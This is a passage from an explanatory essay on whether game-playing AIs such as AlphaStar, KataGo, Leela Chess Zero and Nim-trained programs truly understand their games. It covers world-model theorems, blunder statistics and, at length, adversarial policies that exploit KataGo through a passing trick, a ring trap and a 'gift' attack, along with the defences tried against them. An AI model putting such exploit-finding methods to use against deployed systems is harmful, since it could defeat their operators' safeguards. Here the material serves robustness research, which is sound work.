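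The post's author replied that programs of this family had learned with the help of a built-in search through possible moves, which did much of the reasoning for the network. Others in the discussion noted that such a search is impractical in StarCraft because the players can't see everything, have too many possible actions and play for too many steps. The commenter answered that AlphaGo Zero needs the search only during training. Once trained, the network produces good moves without it, so the computation those moves require must happen inside the network.

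By this point the two largely agreed that a network could learn causal reasoning in principle, but the author thought existing methods would need a prohibitive amount of computing and expected that a new kind of architecture would be necessary. The commenter thought larger networks might be enough, and guessed that one competitive with a human would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters. AlphaStar had 139 million, so even a trillion would be about 7,000 times as many.

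AlphaStar's faults could come from a network that was too small or from one of the wrong kind, since both could fail in the same way. A much larger network trained by the same method would be a better test. If it still repeated failing plans in unfamiliar situations, that would support the view that such mistakes reveal missing understanding. If those faults disappeared along with the others, there would be little reason to think AlphaStar had lacked a special ability.

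### What a capable policy must contain

The main theorem of *General agents contain world models*, mentioned earlier, helps to show when a policy can be a mere collection of habits. The paper defines a world model as an approximation of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem concerns agents that can pursue many different goals, each of which may require several sub-goals in order. The number of sub-goals is the depth of the goal. An agent meets the standard for depth n and failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem says that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

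|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose action a in state s leads to s′ with a probability of 0.3, which the observer doesn't know. The observer offers two goals, both requiring the agent to do a in s ten times. The agent achieves one goal if s′ follows at most k times and the other if it follows more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. The chance of at most two occurrences is 38 per cent, and of at most three, 65 per cent. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" when k is 2 or less and "at most k" when k is 3 or more. The observer varies k, sees where the agent switches, and concludes that the probability is about 0.3. The agent could not have chosen well without this information somewhere in its policy.

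Imperfect agents can know less. The following table gives the largest possible error for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1.

| True probability | Largest error if n = 101 | Largest error if n = 10,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.068 | 0.0068 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.00047 |

With n = 101, the possible error for the rare outcome is almost five times its probability, so the agent's policy may not distinguish that outcome from an impossible one. With n = 10,001, the policy must also reflect the rare outcome. A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent that is perfect only at goals for the next step need not contain a world model.

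This result counts against the idea that an agent could succeed at a wide range of long tasks by habit alone. It does not establish that AlphaStar had a world model, because AlphaStar's main goal was winning, and nobody showed that it was competent at the many other goals the theorem requires. The allowance for rare transitions doesn't explain the Lurker game either, because it covers unlikely results of an action, and a detector reliably reveals Lurkers. AlphaStar may rarely have needed a detector in training. A program that trains only to win loses little by handling a rare situation badly, and the theorem doesn't address that.

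StarCraft also falls outside the original theorem because its players can't see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to such environments and to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. (An agent that tossed a coin between the two bets would succeed at least half as often as a perfect one, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices.) But the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, as StarCraft players do.

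A world model in this sense doesn't have to include all the causal knowledge that orthonormal had in mind. If two things always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) shows that agents need approximate causal knowledge to keep performing well when their environment changes in many different ways. Critics of AlphaStar apply a similar test of understanding when they look at how it plays in unfamiliar conditions. However, the result covers agents that adapt to a large set of changes, so a single failure to adapt shows only that an agent falls short of that standard.

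An agent that fails completely at one task may still have a world model. *General agents contain world models* reports experiments with agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover fairly accurate models from the agents' choices because the agents did well on average. A player may also have an accurate model and plan badly with it. In the Lurker game, AlphaStar's policy might have lacked the information that detectors reveal invisible units, or it might have contained that information but not used it.

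More games under altered conditions could help separate these possibilities. For example, Dark Templar, a Protoss unit, are also invisible. If AlphaStar built detectors against them but not against Lurkers, it would have a narrow gap in its knowledge. If it sometimes built detectors by habit but never in response to an invisible unit, that would support the critics' claim that it had learned the action without its purpose.

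### The surplus workers

All of this assumes that observers can recognise a mistake. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professional players. It tended to build more workers than it needed to gather resources at full speed. This looked wasteful by the standards of the time, but the extra workers could replace those killed when the opponent raided AlphaStar's base. StarCraft fans spent much of early 2019 discussing whether AlphaStar had discovered something that professionals had missed.

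Professionals did not take up the idea. A commenter under orthonormal's post counted 1,003 games played since then in the GSL, a leading professional tournament, and at the end of 2020 knew of none in which a player had built surplus workers as protection against raids. The consensus seemed to be that AlphaStar's habit, which had for a time looked like a discovery, was a mistake after all.

The professionals may well be right, since they have strong reasons to copy anything that wins games. But StarCraft has no tablebase that could confirm this, and the best number of workers depends on the opponents. Suppose, as an invented example, that surplus workers raise the chance of winning by 6 percentage points in games with a serious raid and lower it by 2 points in all other games. Building them is then worthwhile if more than a quarter of games include such a raid. The same habit could therefore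 be right in a league full of agents that raid constantly and wrong in a professional tournament.

Experts also disagree about AlphaStar's overall style. In DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Diego Schwimer calls its play "unimaginably unusual" and wonders how much of the game professionals have explored. Liu finds its strategies dull and reports that it used much the same plan in 93.3 per cent of its Zerg games.

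The trapped units are a much clearer case of a mistake. Lifting a factory would have freed them with almost no loss, whatever the opponent was doing. Instead, AlphaStar destroyed one of its own buildings, then spent resources to replace it and was about to trap the units again. This was a mistake because another available action was better against practically any opponent. The same can't be said of the surplus workers, which help against some opponents and hurt against others.

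## Go programs that beat champions and lose to amateurs

The Go program KataGo makes some mistakes that are as clear as AlphaStar's trapped units, and researchers have measured how often an opponent can cause them. When they began in 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program to play against it, and this program beat KataGo in nearly every game but lost to a beginner.

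Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Stones of the same colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against good defence, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

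### How researchers trained an opponent for KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search tries likely continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. Its size is measured in visits, which are roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's network without any search is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and that with 128 visits KataGo is stronger than any human.

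KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang's group used a similar method for their own program, with three changes:

- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which did not learn from the games.
- When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use the numbers inside it.
- It started with a random network and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

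The first strategy from this training exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules that KataGo used in these games, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, even if one side's stones there are practically dead. The trained opponent secured one corner, left a few stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo then passed and lost. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training that took 0.13 per cent of the computing used for KataGo. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

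*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, because two humans would have agreed that KataGo had won. It was also easy to fix. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the trained opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second opponent against the corrected version, and it learned a different strategy, which is to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, a GPU-day being one day's work by one processor of a type common in AI research. They estimated that this was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's computing, which lowers the share to about 10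 per cent. The table shows the second opponent's results against KataGo without the correction for passing. The second opponent used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour for each move even on an expensive home computer.

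The researchers got these results without building a better Go player. Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, played the second opponent twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page of game records from the project. The team also let the public play against it on a Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. In all these games, its search modeled the humans as KataGo, which may have hurt its play, but the researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much.

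### How the ring trap works

An expert on the team analysed a typical game. The trained opponent started badly, and before the tenth move KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 per cent. On move 20, the opponent began to build a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones eventually joined up into a ring. Starting on move 74, the opponent spent more than a hundred moves enclosing the ring from the outside. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost both the ring and the game.

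The expert thought that even someone who had played Go for a few months might have found a saving move. According to Tseng and colleagues, amateurs can defend against such attacks almost every time, for example by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, then collapsed, often only one move before the capture.

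More search reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost, the expert found the last position from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. The researchers then gave it a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost even with a million visits per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five. A beginner who saves the ring examines only a handful of positions, so the beginner's advantage cannot come from calculating more. KataGo's network evaluates the ring wrongly, and the search has to reach positions very close to the capture before the error disappears.

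People can set the same trap. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times. He studied the trained opponent's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server where he played. He lost the other game despite capturing the ring, because the program had enough points elsewhere. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would win practically every game against anyone.

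Other programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine won six of nine games against another strong program, Leela Zero, at 4,096 visits, and also beat it at 100,000. The trained opponent, which had practised only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against a third program, ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The trained opponent was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs.

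Many amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 to practise and to analyse their games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. It had not shown up in ordinary games because large rings of this kind hardly ever appear in them.

### Wu's double-counting hypothesis

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in a 2023 LessWrong discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means each layer updates every point of the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about distant stones therefore has to travel through many layers. A simple way to count the liberties of a large group would be to pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way.

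This method works for a line of stones. Suppose a group is a row of 12 stones, each with one liberty that no other stone shares. At the fifth stone, the totals from the two sides are 4 and 7. Adding the stone's own liberty gives 12, the correct count.

If the 12 stones instead form a ring, again with 12 liberties, the messages have no end at which to stop, so the same liberties are counted repeatedly. After t steps, each stone has received t liberties from each side and, including its own, counts 2t + 1. The count is 23 after 11 steps and 81 after 40. A network that counted like this would treat the ring as almost impossible to capture. The method also works for groups with branches, as long as no branch leads back to the start.

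A network could avoid the error by keeping track of which liberties it has already counted, but that takes a more complicated procedure. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one in a thousand games. Even if KataGo lost every such game, correcting the fault would raise its expected score in ordinary play by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than one Elo point against an equal opponent. Training on ordinary games therefore did very little to favor the more complicated procedure. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

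Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the type of network and the lack of examples together caused the problem, even if the details of the explanation were wrong. His main evidence was that when he edited positions to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded, the network's evaluation often became accurate again.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons inside the network, using pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that only one contained a complete ring. The network's activity differed sharply in a few places in its 26th layer. The same places changed when KataGo later trained on ring positions. The difference disappeared in a pair where neither position contained a ring. These tests show that the network responds to the ring itself, but they don't show that it counts liberties twice. To show that, researchers would have to find a quantity inside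 the network that tracks the number of liberties and check whether it is too high for rings.

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which a single layer can combine information from any two points on the board. They estimated that with 32,768 visits per move it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. They then trained the ring opponent further against it, and the transformer program lost 78 per cent of the games with 65,536 visits per move. The original ring opponent, which had never played against such a network, won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer program used 512 visits.

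So a program can have the weakness without using convolution. KataGo may still count liberties the way Wu described, while the transformer fails for some other reason. The other half of his explanation, the lack of examples, could also still be right, because both programs learned from games against themselves, in which rings are rare. Tseng and colleagues think this training is the most likely cause, since a program that only plays itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

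### Attempts to remove the weakness

If KataGo has this weakness because it saw too few examples, more examples should fix it. From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of its practice games began from positions in which the ring trap was already under way, and Wu later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The training worked against the original ring opponent, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang's group then trained their program for another 1,155 GPU-days. It learned a slightly different form of the trap and won 47 per cent of its games against the same version of KataGo using 4,096 visits.

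Tseng and colleagues examined later versions that had trained on these positions for longer. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and the ring opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The transformer program was their third defence. The table gives the main results, and its last column compares the total computing that went into the attacking program with the total for the defended one.

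| Defended program | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | Ring | 78% | 467% |

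The last attack's compute looks large by comparison only because the transformer program had so little training. The program received 563 GPU-days of training, while the attacker started from the original ring opponent, which had already received more than 2,200, and needed about 400 more.

In the gift attack, which was new and did not involve a ring, KataGo let its opponent capture two stones for no good reason and then needed to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, so a dead group of the opponent's came back to life. The network had trained under this rule and received a list of the moves it forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing. But the attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

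In the nine-round experiment, KataGo learned to beat each new opponent in more than 95 per cent of games with 256 visits. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion had predicted that KataGo might learn to avoid rings in one corner of the board, then forget this while learning to avoid them in another. Tseng's group found that, with at least 16 visits, each new version of KataGo could usually still beat all the earlier opponents, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. To a human, the new traps looked much like the old ones and were no harder to escape. They differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the particular kinds of ring it had met, without learning what they had in common.

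The defence still made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. But the defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With the same number of visits, the original KataGo beat the version with nine rounds of extra training in 66 per cent of games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. They tested no version of KataGo later than May 2024.

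These experiments also bear on whether KataGo's mistakes were excusable by the standard of bounded optimality. KataGo learned to resist the original trap from a tiny share of its practice games, so a small change to its training could probably have prevented its first losses. Nobody has shown whether a network of that size could resist every form of the trap and still play ordinary games as well as before.

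### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (2023), the LessWrong post Wu commented on, argues that the strongest Go programs are not superhuman because strong humans can beat them. One commenter objected that the humans were only carrying out a plan that a computer had found through a great deal of computation. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that someone who beats Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, with an opening idea from a computer has still beaten him. The author thought that games are won by knowing something the opponent doesn't, wherever the knowledge comes from.

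The commenter replied with a thought experiment. Suppose someone queried a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and trained a program to find his weaknesses. It would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten him. The experiment also raises the question of whether any human champion would look as vulnerable as KataGo after such treatment. Nobody can run it, but a copy of Carlsen that never learned from a defeat would probably have some weakness that an opponent could exploit repeatedly.

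The thought experiment makes it less surprising that KataGo has a weakness, but it doesn't explain why the weakness is so elementary that beginners could see it. Finding it took an enormous amount of computation, but escaping the trap takes only elementary knowledge of Go. A weaker player would normally struggle to recognise a hidden flaw in a champion's opening play, let alone correct it.

Tseng and colleagues use this difference to define a standard they call human robustness. In their definition, an all-knowing observer may hand some of a program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is not human-robust if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. None of the Go programs they tested met the standard.

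The word "intentionally" is there because weak players sometimes avoid a mistake for bad reasons. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This usually wastes moves, but it can accidentally remove stones that an attacker needs for a trap. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early, weak version of KataGo. At one stage of training, their program was winning more often against later versions but less often against this one. They suspect that the early version judged the positions no better but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which saved it by accident. So avoiding a mistake does not always show that a weaker player understands more. In the ring positions, though, people who save the ring can explain why it is in danger.

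Stuart Russell, a co-author of the study by Wang's group, told the Financial Times in February 2023 that people had been far too hasty in ascribing superhuman intelligence to machines. He argued that these systems understand only the specific situations they have met and cannot generalise in ways that people find easy. This second claim is too strong for KataGo, which plays most middle-game positions better than any professional, even though almost all of them are new to it. It generalises very well across the positions that ordinary play produces, but badly to large rings. Russell's warning against inferring too much from victories is better supported, since years of victories had not revealed that KataGo misjudged something so basic.

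Gleave and colleagues distinguish between average and worst cases. A program can surpass the best professionals in typical positions and do worse than an amateur in a few others. On this reading, KataGo is superhuman if the word refers to results in ordinary games, but not if it means playing at least as well as people in every kind of position. The two sides agree on almost all the facts about KataGo and mostly disagree about what "superhuman" should mean.

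KataGo resembles the invented program A from the discussion of bounded optimality, which played every common position correctly and every rare one wrongly. Its ability is uneven, but its average results don't show this unless opponents steer the game towards the rare positions. The ring mistakes are strong evidence that KataGo lacks a general grasp of when a large group is in danger, but little evidence against the rest of its ability, which gave it overwhelming advantages in the same games before it lost the ring.

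No single rating can even roughly predict the ring opponent's results against both KataGo and people. Its win rate against KataGo with 4,096 visits is 97.3 per cent, which by the Elo formula would put it about 620 points higher. The researchers estimate that KataGo at that setting is far stronger than any human. Yet a novice beat the ring opponent twice, and its games against the public gave it a novice's rank.

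## What solved positions show about skill and mistakes

Whether a player makes a mistake depends on both the player and the position, as KataGo's trouble with large rings illustrates. To separate the two influences, researchers need many decisions by players of different strength in positions with known minimax values. In chess, those positions are the endgames that the tablebases cover.

### How often people blunder in endgames

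Anderson and colleagues collected about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They took every position with at most six pieces and used a tablebase to check whether the move played was a blunder. They excluded lost positions, where nobody can blunder, which left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

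To measure how dangerous a position is, they counted its legal moves, n, and the blunders among them, b. The ratio b/n is the position's blunder potential, the chance that someone who picked a move at random would blunder. Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula describes roughly how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any one of the sound moves as any one of the blunders. The probability of a blunder is then

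b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit is c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players.

In a position with 20 legal moves, 12 of which are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.6. For amateurs, the eight sound moves have a combined weight of 8 × 15 = 120 and the blunders a weight of 12, so the formula gives 12/132, or about 9 per cent. For top players it gives 12/812, or about 1.5 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of blunders.

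| Blunders among 20 moves | Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 0.6 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 16 | 0.8 | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| 18 | 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this formula, top players should blunder more often at a potential of 0.9 than amateurs do at 0.3. In the recorded games, players rated 2700 did blunder more often at 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

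### Danger and skill

Higher-rated players blundered less often at every level of blunder potential, but blunder potential mattered more than rating. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, the weakest players blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did when it was 0.2 higher. The rating gap between these players is large, since the Elo formula gives a player rated 600 points above an opponent an expected score of about 0.97 per game.

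Both facts can be true because a game consists of many decisions. Suppose one player blunders in 2 per cent of decisions and another in 4 per cent. The difference is almost invisible on any single move, but over 50 moves the first player averages one blunder and the second averages two, which is enough to decide many games. Anderson and colleagues mention a similar result from baseball, where a player's batting average explains very little of what happens in a single turn at bat. They suggest that their finding surprises people because of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute what people do to who they are rather than to their situation.

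A given rise in rating cut the blunder rate by about the same proportion in safe positions as in dangerous ones. If weak players blunder twice as often as strong players at a blunder potential of 0.3, they also blunder about twice as often at 0.8, so the likelihood ratio of a blunder is about 2 in both cases. Blunder potential therefore helps to predict how often players will blunder, but on average a blunder is about equally strong evidence that a player is weak in safe and dangerous positions.

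The link between rating and blunders varies more across individual positions. Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so the researchers could compare players of different ratings in exactly the same position. In most of the examples they show, stronger players blundered less. In some, rating made no difference, and in a few, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, so a blunder in one of those positions is slight evidence that the player is strong. In those few examples, the player to move had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose. Perhaps stronger players were following a rule that works in most similar positions and fails in these, but the study did not test this.

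### Predicting who will blunder

The researchers then tried to predict blunders. They assembled 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained decision trees (sets of yes-or-no questions about each decision) to identify the blunders.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
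| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Everything together | 75% |

The further measures of difficulty described the opponent's choices one move later. A blunder is harder to recognise if most replies to it would give the advantage straight back. In such cases, players were more likely to go wrong when only one move was sound, but less likely when only one move was a blunder. The researchers could not explain the second result.

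In an online quiz, chess players saw two positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. About 720 people gave some 6,000 answers, and 69 per cent were right. The program got 79 per cent right on the same kind of question, mostly by using blunder potential. So experienced players may not be good judges of how excusable someone else's mistake was.

Ratings predicted blunders better when the position was held fixed. In 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each, predictions based on rating alone were correct 62 per cent of the time, and adding time raised this to 63 per cent. Ratings had looked almost useless in the larger test because some positions were much more dangerous than others.

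Even in these fast games, the blunder rate barely changed with the time remaining until a player had less than about ten seconds left, when it rose steeply. Players also blundered more on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position, presumably because people think longest when they don't know what to do.

All the amateur decisions come from games where each player had three minutes for the whole game. Tournament players usually have far longer, so the gap between 15 and 100 reflects thinking time as well as skill. Strong players also tend to resign or agree to a draw once the result is clear, which probably leaves the harder endgames in the top-level data. Nobody has shown that positions with 20 or 30 pieces behave like positions with six.

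Blunder potential is also a crude measure of difficulty, since it ignores how easy the sound moves are to find. Suppose a player has just lost a queen and can recapture, and the other 29 legal moves all lose. The blunder potential is 0.97, and the formula predicts that 66 per cent of amateurs will blunder, though nearly all would recapture. The measure works well on average over many positions, but a high blunder potential doesn't show that a particular mistake was hard to avoid.

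### Leela Chess Zero against the tablebases

Researchers can test a program on every position in a tablebase, including those that never come up in games. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. Like KataGo, it combines a neural network with a search and learned by playing against itself. They compared a strong network from 2021 with an early one that had little training. Each network played both without search and with a search of 400 simulations per move, which correspond roughly to KataGo's visits.

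The table counts blunders in endgames where each side has a king and one other piece. It covers all positions in which at least one legal move was a blunder.

| Endgame | Positions | Early network | Early, with search | Strong network | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
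| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across all these positions, the early network blundered in 10 per cent and the strong one in 0.23 per cent. Search cut these rates to 0.83 and 0.0035 per cent, so the strong network with search blundered about once in 29,000 positions. It made no blunders with three pieces on the board. These rates are not comparable with those for people, because people faced only positions that arose in their games, often with five or six pieces on the board.

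With search, Leela's remaining mistakes all came in positions where the win, or the loss it had to avoid, took many plies to complete. In the queen against rook endgame, the network without search made more mistakes at distances from checkmate that are rare in the tablebase. Only 3.4 per cent of the tested positions in that endgame are draws, and the network misplayed 2 per cent of them, compared with 0.15 per cent of the wins. This fits the idea that learned players do worst in rare kinds of position. However, Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games, so they could not test the idea directly.

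The search itself caused some mistakes. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Without search, the network ranked the pawn move slightly higher, but it evaluated the position after the king move as slightly better than the one after the pawn move. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations relied on that evaluation and switched to the king move. At about 2,200 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm that the pawn move wins, and from 2,700 it chose that move again.

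With more pieces on the board, Leela can overlook a forced win even after a very long search. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave it a famous puzzle with a forced checkmate, and it failed to find the solution after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5 per cent followed one tempting capture and 7.4 per cent followed the check that begins the mate. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a position from a real game in which Leela missed a five-move checkmate after searching more than a million positions. They note that a traditional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once. So a position that is very hard for one strong program can be easy for another.

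### The perfect rule for Nim

The computer scientists Bei Zhou and Søren Riis were mainly interested in Nim, the heap game mentioned earlier. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the rule for perfect play in 1901.

The rule uses binary numbers, which write every heap as a sum of ones, twos, fours and so on. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, gives the example of three heaps with 3, 5 and 7 counters:

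| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row, called the nim-sum, has a 1 under each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 under the others. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making it zero. Here, taking one counter from any of the three heaps makes every column even, so there are three winning moves.

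The rule works because a move changes only one heap. If every column is even, changing one heap must make at least one column odd, so nobody can move from one zero position to another. If some columns are odd, a player can always make them all even by reducing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so a player who always leaves zero will eventually take the last counter.

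The position with 3, 5 and 7 counters has 15 legal moves, 12 of which are blunders, so its blunder potential is 0.8. In chess positions with that blunder potential, the amateur players blundered about a fifth of the time. Someone who knows the rule will blunder in the 3, 5, 7 position only through carelessness.

### Why self-play learning struggles with Nim

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. After each practice game, each program labelled the positions as won or lost according to who won the game. It then trained its network to predict these labels and to imitate the moves its search preferred. During training, the search used 50 to 100 simulations per move.

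The table shows how often the network judged correctly which player was winning. The last column follows from Bouton's rule.

| Starting heaps | Possible positions | Network correct | Positions won for the player to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

On the smallest board, a network that called every position a win for the player to move would be right 90 per cent of the time. The result there is therefore less impressive than it looks against the 50 per cent that Zhou and Riis treat as random guessing. On the larger boards, the trained networks did worse than that rule would have done on a random sample.

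The choice of moves is better evidence. The network clearly beat random choice on the smallest board, but with seven heaps it was hardly better than random. At the start of the seven-heap game, a player can win by taking three counters from the heap of 9, seven from the heap of 11 or eleven from the heap of 13. After more than four million simulations, the search still gave the last two moves about 1 per cent of its attention each. (For the first, the paper reports figures for taking seven counters, which actually loses.)

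Even the five-heap program had surprising gaps. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The network assigned a 97.4 per cent probability to taking eight instead. In more than four million simulations, the search tried the winning move only about nine times, although the game has just 3,840 positions.

The same program played the opening move of its game correctly. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, who gets the best result from the starting position, from an expert, who plays perfectly in any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of 2 and a hundred heaps of 1. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of 2, and after that the players can only remove single counters until none are left. A player who remembers this one move is a champion. An expert must also know what to do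 when the heap of 2 remains but some of the single counters are gone, which depends on whether an odd or even number of them is left.

Neural networks often have trouble learning from examples whether a number is odd or even, a property called parity. When every heap in Nim has one counter or none, the winner depends on the parity of the number of counters, so hiding a single heap leaves no clue about who is winning. In chess, by contrast, someone who sees most of the board can usually make a decent guess. Because partial information is so little help in Nim, a network that has learned part of the rule may play no better than one that has learned nothing, and training has little progress to reward. The program also learns from wrong labels in early practice games, because weak players often lose positions they could have won.

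To check this explanation, Zhou and Riis replaced the network on the five-heap board with a table that stored each position separately. With the table, the program eventually picked good moves in about 80 per cent of positions, roughly twice the share it reached with the network. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem was how the network generalised, since the rest of the program stayed the same.

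The researchers also changed the rules of Nim so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. They report that the program learned to play this version perfectly within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in this version is to take one counter at a time, which makes it easier than Nim in almost every respect. The quick success shows that the program could learn something, but it doesn't show that parity was the only obstacle in the original game.

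Zhou and Riis do not claim to have shown that such programs cannot master Nim. They used one fairly small network, which had to learn that the order of the heaps makes no difference, and they left several improved versions of AlphaZero's method untested.

### Whether networks can represent the rule

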